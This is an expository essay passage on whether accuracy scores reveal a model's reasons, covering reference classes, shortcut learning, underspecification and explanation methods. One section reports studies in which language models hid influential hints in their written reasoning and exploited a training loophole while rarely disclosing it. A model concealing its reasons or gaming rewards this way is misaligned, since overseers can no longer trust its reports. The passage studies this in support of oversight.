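Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, are more optimistic. They point out that when two models disagree about a group of people, the lender can check how many of that group default. Suppose one model gives 500 applicants a 20% risk of default and the other gives them 60%. Whatever share of them defaults, at least one model must be off by 20 points or more, and the lender can correct it. Repeating this makes both models more accurate and brings them closer together.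 For typical starting accuracy, Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases would be enough for two models to agree to within 5 points on 95% of people. The estimate leaves out constant factors, so it only indicates the rough scale.

This is a good answer to the worry that the choice of model is arbitrary for huge numbers of people, but it helps the taxi driver less. She may be among the remaining 5%, and even if two models closely agree about her, their estimates of 49% and 51% fall on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off. The method also requires outcomes for the people in dispute, which the lender won't have if it refused them. Roth and Tolbert accept that no amount of data solves the reference class problem for a single person.

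### The gatecrashers

Courts decide single cases, and legal philosophers have long argued about whether a rate can be enough to decide one. Suppose 1,000 people watched a rodeo and 999 got in without paying. The organiser sues one spectator, John, and has no evidence about him except these numbers. In a civil case, the organiser usually needs to show only that its claim is more likely than not, and here the probability is 99.9%. Yet most people think John should win. L. Jonathan Cohen introduced puzzles of this kind in 1977.

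This is odd because courts accept much weaker evidence of other kinds. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes an accident in which a witness recognises a bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. A court may rely on her even if she is right only about 70% of the time, but it probably won't find the company liable if the only evidence is that the company runs 70% of the buses in town.

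Their explanation is *sensitivity*. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have identified it as a Blue Bus. But if John had paid, the attendance figures would look almost exactly the same.

The lender's 95% is insensitive in this way because it would be the same whether or not the taxi driver was going to repay. The model's prediction about her can be sensitive, since it depends on her application. In the figures above, the model predicted default for 72% of the regular earners who defaulted and only 1% of those who repaid. But among irregular earners, it predicted default for half of those who defaulted and half of those who repaid, so its prediction for someone like the taxi driver is no more sensitive than the attendance figures.

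In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher restate their view that sensitivity alone doesn't justify the legal rule. A court's job is to decide cases well, and it isn't obvious why it should accept more mistakes for the sake of sensitivity. *Sense and “Sensitivity”* (Enoch and Fisher, 2015) connects sensitivity to incentives. If courts held spectators liable on the numbers alone, buying a ticket would not protect John, so he would have less reason to buy one. Similarly, a lender that refuses all taxi drivers gives them no reason to keep their debts low.

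Defenders of statistical evidence reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. The witness's 70% is itself a success rate measured on other occasions. If the organiser sued all 1,000 spectators, ruling against everyone would produce one mistake, compared with 999 if the court ruled for everyone. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) also denies that reasons unrelated to accuracy straightforwardly show that statistics can't be enough for liability. This reply is stronger for lending than for courts, because a lender is forecasting what an applicant will do, not blaming her for something she did.

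But it assumes everyone agrees on the rate. Roth and Tolbert quote a version by Renée Jorgensen Bolinger in which 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Ten spectators are former boy scouts, of whom nine paid, and three are Canadian, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% based on all spectators, 10% based on former boy scouts and 33% based on Canadians, so a court that wanted to decide by the numbers would first have to choose a group.

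### Cases the data do not cover

The lender could try to recognise applicants for whom its average is a poor guide. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, propose a warning based on the data alone, without looking at the model. For each new applicant, a program finds a fixed number of the most similar past borrowers and checks two things:

- how far away they are, since distant neighbours mean that the data contain few people like her
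- how mixed their outcomes are, since a group that is half defaulters gives the model little to go on

It turns each of these into a probability, so the loan officer can see why the program issued a warning. In experiments with several kinds of data and model, predictions were wrong more often where the warnings were stronger. Shahbazi and Asudeh advise against relying on such predictions for critical decisions.

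A probability from the model itself may not provide this warning. The model was as confident in giving 86% to borrowers with irregular incomes as it was with anyone else. But the program needs a measure of similarity, and choosing one raises the reference class problem again. Its designer must decide whether a taxi driver is more like a bus driver with the same income or a seasonal worker with the same debts.

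If the lender *abstains* on flagged cases, it passes them to loan officers. Suppose the program flags exactly the 200 borrowers with irregular incomes. The model's accuracy on the remaining 9,800 is 95.9%, but part of that gain comes from leaving out the hard cases. Whether the lender makes fewer mistakes overall depends on the loan officers. If they are right about 70% of the 200, total accuracy rises from 95% to 95.4%, and if they are right about 50%, it stays at 95%.

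Abstaining can also leave many cases for people to decide. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that if an organisation abstains wherever equally good models conflict, the share of cases it passes on equals the ambiguity. On the COMPAS data, that would be 44% of people. Applicants with unusual circumstances would also wait longer for an answer than everyone else. The taxi driver might still prefer that, since a loan officer can ask for a full year of her accounts. But the lender should record how its officers' decisions turn out, because its 95% test doesn't measure how well they judge the cases the model passes on.

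## Whether a good score reveals the reasons for a decision

A loan officer who takes over the taxi driver's case may want to know why the model predicted a default. She can't find out from the model's test score, because testers calculate it from predictions and outcomes alone. Two models that make the same prediction on every test case get the same score, even if they rely on different factors.

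### Two rules with one record

Suppose the lender's website sends anyone who has missed a payment in the past year to a call centre, while everyone else applies online. In the 10,000 test loans, the applicants who missed a payment are then exactly those who applied by phone. Rule A predicts a default if the applicant has missed a payment, and rule B predicts one if she applied by phone.

| Missed a payment | Applied by phone | Test loans | Defaults | Rule A predicts | Rule B predicts |
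|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,000 | 860 | Default | Default |
| No | No | 9,000 | 360 | Repayment | Repayment |
| No | Yes | 0 | No data | Repayment | Default |
| Yes | No | 0 | No data | Default | Repayment |

Both rules correctly predict the outcomes of 9,500 loans. The taxi driver has never missed a payment, but she phones the call centre between fares. Rule A predicts that she will repay, and rule B predicts that she will default. The lender can't tell from the test which rule its model follows, and testing it on a million more loans from the same website wouldn't help. A higher score wouldn't help either. If every borrower who had missed a payment had defaulted and all the others had repaid, both rules would be 100% accurate and would still disagree about her.

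### Good scores with bad reasons

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems, tapping out the answers with his hoof, and his performance satisfied a commission of experts. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the person asking didn't know the answer. Hans had been responding to small cues in people's posture and faces. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains, machine-learning researchers now use his name for models that rely on unintended cues, called shortcuts, for their answers.

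The best-known example in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image. On horses, the neural network had an average precision of 81.6 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5, where 100 would mean ranking every photograph of a horse above every photograph without one. The scores alone gave little reason to prefer either classifier for detecting horses.

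Lapuschkin and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output among an image's pixels. The neural network's output was attributed mostly to the horse and its rider. For some photographs, the largest share of the Fisher vector classifier's output was attributed to a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and for years nobody using the collection had noticed. The classifier no longer detected a horse when the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, and it detected one when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car.

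The tag was on a fifth of the photographs, so it can't account for most of the classifier's score. Some retellings overstate its role. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says the classifier identified horses almost perfectly because of the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the LRP results for all the horse photographs, they found that the classifier also used horses with riders and the wooden hurdles at riding events. The classifier used both good and bad reasons, and the score didn't separate them.

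The neural network also learned a shortcut. Its developers had padded the edges of the photographs to make them square, and the network treated plain blue padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected explanations one at a time and found it only by grouping them.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the design of several published models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The 408 positive images came from a public collection that drew on scientific papers and websites, while the more than 112,000 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore separated positive images from negative ones perfectly, as phone applications did for the lender.

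The models predicted COVID-19 very well on held-out X-rays from the same sources as their training data, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Heatmaps of what the models relied on often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

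A test at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. The position of the patient's shoulders in the frame differed between positive and negative images in both the original and the Spanish data, so some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may also have come from shortcuts. Better data can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast, and found them in a popular public set of COVID-19 X-rays but not in three sets that medical professionals had curated. Those three sets could still contain other shortcuts. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason.

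*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project in which neural networks predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than any other method. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. A separate program that learned readable rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The team inferred that the networks must have learned this rule too, although nobody saw it in them. The team could have corrected for asthma, but rejected the networks because it could not know what else needed correcting.

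They had good reason to worry. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 patients from that research. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too get earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern as well, but nobody suspected it because the rule-learning program had not produced a rule for it.

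The same reason, in a model with the same score, can be acceptable for one use of a prediction and bad for another. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unaltered pneumonia model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual care, while a hospital would have to repair it before using it to choose treatments.

### Models that differ only in a random seed

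These cases became well known because something went wrong, so they don't show how common the problem is. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues deliberately looked for the problem in several fields in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). *Underspecification* means that many different models fit the data and pass the same test equally well, so passing the test doesn't determine which of them the developer gets.

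They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model. If each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days on average, the number of infected people initially grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Data from the first weeks reveal this rate but not β and D separately. The two forecasts below use invented values.

| | β | D | Early growth rate per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
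|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| Forecast 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5% |

Both forecasts fit the early weeks equally well, and both would pass a held-out test on other days from those weeks. A health service deciding how many beds to prepare would need to know which forecast was right. Researchers would have to use other evidence to find out, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

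In their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard classifier on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices a training program makes. Their average accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers also ran *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen or altered to check for a particular weakness. Average accuracy on heavily pixelated photographs was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

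All 50 copies did much worse on pixelated images, which is an ordinary effect of distribution shift. The evidence for underspecification is that the size of the drop varied so much between copies. A copy's ordinary score barely predicted its score on pixelated images. The copies' scores varied less on brightened photographs and on photographs of objects in unusual settings, where the standard deviation was only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

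Another experiment came closer to measuring reasons. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, again varying only the seeds. Accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. To see how far each model relied on gender stereotypes, they gave it sentences in which "he" or "she" might refer to someone with a particular job, and checked whether its answers correlated with the share of women in that job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy. Someone who picked the most accurate model could easily have chosen one that relied heavily on gender stereotypes.

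D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which a bad reason improves the score. For example, one skin-cancer model relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks were informative in the test images, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower. Removing the asthma pattern would probably also make the model do slightly worse on held-out patients, so a hospital that chose models by their scores would tend to keep it.

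When the problem is underspecification, the developer may be able to avoid the bad reason without losing accuracy. In the pronoun experiment, models that relied less on gender were about as accurate as the others.

### What a score rules out

A good score does rule out some reasons. If the lender's model had relied only on something unrelated to repayment, such as borrowers' star signs, we would not expect it to beat the 87.8% achieved by predicting repayment for everyone. The model scored 95%, so it must use something connected with repayment in the test data. The individual predictions rule out more. If the model predicted repayment for even one borrower who had missed a payment, it doesn't simply follow rule A.

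A test provides evidence against a bad reason when it includes cases in which that reason leads to wrong answers. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 borrowers had applied by phone without missing a payment, and 19 of them repaid. Rule A would judge 19 of the 20 correctly, and rule B only one. They would score 95.0% and 94.8% overall. The lender might well ignore that difference, but anyone who looked at those 20 loans would easily see how the rules differed.

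This is a good argument for large, varied tests that report results for separate groups, as people who defend relying on measured results recommend. The Spanish X-rays were useful because some of the shortcuts didn't work on them. But the lender probably wouldn't create a group for people who phoned but hadn't missed a payment unless it already suspected that phoning mattered.

### Changing one feature

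The lender can also create the missing case. It takes the taxi driver's application, changes "phone" to "online", keeps everything else the same and runs the model again. If the prediction switches from default to repayment, the original prediction depended on how she applied. Pfungst did much the same when he changed only whether the questioner knew the answer.

D'Amour and colleagues call this a *contrastive evaluation*. Nobody submitted the altered application, so there is no outcome to compare the prediction with, and the test is no longer historical. The lender instead judges the result against a requirement, such as that a prediction must not depend on how a person applied. That requirement has to come from the lender's knowledge of lending or from the law.

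D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients. They trained 15 copies on the records of 703,782 patients, and all of them got similar scores. They then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that don't bear directly on the diagnosis. A model that relied on the patient's condition rather than hospital routines should have made roughly the same predictions as before. But the predictions changed. In two copies that differed only in their random seed, they changed by very different amounts and mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary result, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test.

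Such results need careful interpretation. As D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, kidney function varies over the day, so some sensitivity to time may be medically reasonable. An altered input may also be unrealistic. If the lender doubles an applicant's income but leaves her tax payments unchanged, the model's answer may not reflect how it treats real people.

An unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature either. Suppose the model predicts a default if the applicant has missed a payment *or* applied by phone. For someone who has done both, changing either fact alone leaves the prediction unchanged. The lender would have to change both at once to discover that they matter, and with dozens of features there are far too many combinations to try all of them.

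### Testing the explanations

Explanation methods can suggest which features to change. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that an explanation of a single image can reveal a shortcut like the copyright tag. But the explanations may be wrong, and people can easily mistake a convincing picture for a correct one.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the model they are supposed to explain. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. This destroyed what the classifier had learned, so a map of its reasons should have changed a great deal. The maps from some methods, such as Grad-CAM, did change, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the layers nearest the output became random. They still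 looked sensible because they traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can do without any training.

A method that passes this check may still be inaccurate, since the check shows only that its maps depend on the model. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found that versions of LRP failed a similar check. It therefore matters that Lapuschkin and colleagues also removed the tag and saw the answer change, a result that doesn't depend on the heatmap being accurate. DeGrave and colleagues likewise swapped the letters and confirmed what their heatmaps had suggested.

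Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. It covers methods that give each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction and satisfy two conditions:

- *Completeness*: the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction.
- *Linearity*: if a model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

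SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods for explaining a model's decisions, score how much each input contributed to a decision. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for neural networks and other flexible models, someone who uses such scores to infer how the model would respond to a change can do no better than guessing.

A model with a single feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender's model uses only income, its average predicted risk is 12%, and it predicts a 40% risk for the taxi driver. By completeness, her income must receive the whole difference of 28 points. She wants to know whether earning 100 more a month would lower her predicted risk. It would if the predicted risk falls steadily as income rises, but it would raise her risk if the model has a bump just above her income. Her income receives 28 points in either case, so she can't tell from that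 score whether earning more would help.

The theorem shows that these methods can mislead people, but not that they usually do. For a simple weighted formula, the contributions are quite informative. But Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that if people first decide exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can work better than many of the more elaborate methods. Answering the taxi driver's question takes only one extra run, with 100 added to her income.

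### Reasons that language models write

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this written reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

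Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score through an unintended loophole. It learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time but mentioned it less than 2% of the time in five of the six settings. If the lender used a language model, a note in the file recording a colleague's low opinion of the taxi driver could change the model's answer, and the model could still write a page about her income without mentioning the note.

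The results depend on how much reasoning a model needs to use the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that models could use only by reasoning step by step. The models' written reasoning then nearly always revealed the hint. So written reasoning may be better evidence about long calculations than about the quick prejudices that a rejected applicant would most want to know about.

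Newer models haven't resolved this question. OpenAI found in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information. A *natural language autoencoder* bypasses the written reasoning by describing a model's internal activity in words and then trying to reconstruct the activity from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares a successful reconstruction to Hans's correct answers, because the reconstruction confirms the output without revealing how the system produced it. A high score for an explanation method can therefore leave the reasons for a decision unknown, just as a high score for the model can.

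### Whether people can use an explanation

Even a true explanation helps the taxi driver only if she can use it. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. They showed 8,860 adults five invented credit applications with an algorithm's decision on each, and paid them for correctly accepting or challenging the decisions. Two decisions were correct. In the other three, the algorithm wrongly refused credit because it had used incorrect data, relied too heavily on one fact, or failed to consider relevant facts such as a very high income.

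Each participant saw one of four explanations, chosen at random. The first described all the data available to the algorithm, including data it hadn't used. The second listed the factors the algorithm had used and their importance. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table gives approximate percentages.

| | All available data | Factors used | Combination | Combination and exact rule |
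|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged the refusal that relied on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |

People who saw more of the algorithm's workings were more satisfied with the information but worse at finding flaws in its logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have made errors harder to spot, or that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and forgot to ask whether the rule was good. The difference doesn't seem to come from a general reluctance or eagerness to challenge refusals, because all four groups did about equally well on the correct refusal.

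Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations are better than none. The researchers also used their own simplified algorithm to decide which refusals were wrong, and a real lender might have agreed with some of those refusals. Still, more than nine in ten people noticed wrong data, so the taxi driver would probably spot an income of 1,300 that should have been 3,100. She would be much less likely to notice that the model had ignored something important.

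### Records and reasons together

People who demand reasons can fairly cite the horses and the X-rays, where a good score hid a reason that nobody would have accepted. The evidence gives less support to the idea that an explanation method can supply the reasons on request. A lender that copies the top factor from such a method into a refusal letter without checking it may misinform the applicant. The lender can check a statement like "with an average income of 1,900, the model would have accepted you" by running the model on the same application with that income.

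People who trust a model because of its score on past cases can answer that tests confirmed nearly all of these faults, whether on images from another country or on altered inputs, and that they would add those tests to the record. This is a sensible reply, but the altered cases have no recorded outcomes, so people who make it can no longer claim that a score on past cases is enough. They also need a way to decide what to alter, and in both image studies the researchers got the idea from an explanation. Even an unreliable method can be worth using for this, since a false lead results only in an extra test.

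### Models that people can read

Another answer is to use a model whose workings people can inspect directly, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. The readable pneumonia model is a *generalised additive model* with a few added pairs of features. It has the form

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk score, each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and g converts between the outcome's scale and the score's. A doctor can look at the curve for age or asthma on a graph. The curves are the model itself, so they can't misdescribe it the way a separate explanation can.

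Caruana and colleagues found that using a readable model did not reduce accuracy. On the pneumonia data, their model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a much less readable method, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression on the same data by about 0.02, so they would have roughly matched the readable model. On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model and the best unreadable one both had an AUC of about 0.78.

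A doctor who disagrees with a curve can change it. The hospital could set the effect of asthma to zero, or make asthma raise the predicted risk, without changing the rest of the model. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because the new model might partly recover the pattern from related features such as wheezing.

But people can see a curve without understanding it. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero, because the hospitals recorded zero when they hadn't measured the heart rate or had assumed it was normal. Someone who didn't know this would badly misread the graph. A doctor with enough patience could work through the pneumonia model's 56 curves and pair effects, but the data for the 30-day task include thousands of features.

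The algorithm in the FCA experiment was a decision tree, one of the most readable kinds of model, yet the people who saw its exact rule were the worst at noticing when the rule was bad. They were members of the public judging one decision at a time, whereas Caruana and colleagues examined a whole model and knew enough about medicine to be suspicious of the asthma curve. A lender that switches to a readable model therefore still needs someone who knows lending well to read it.
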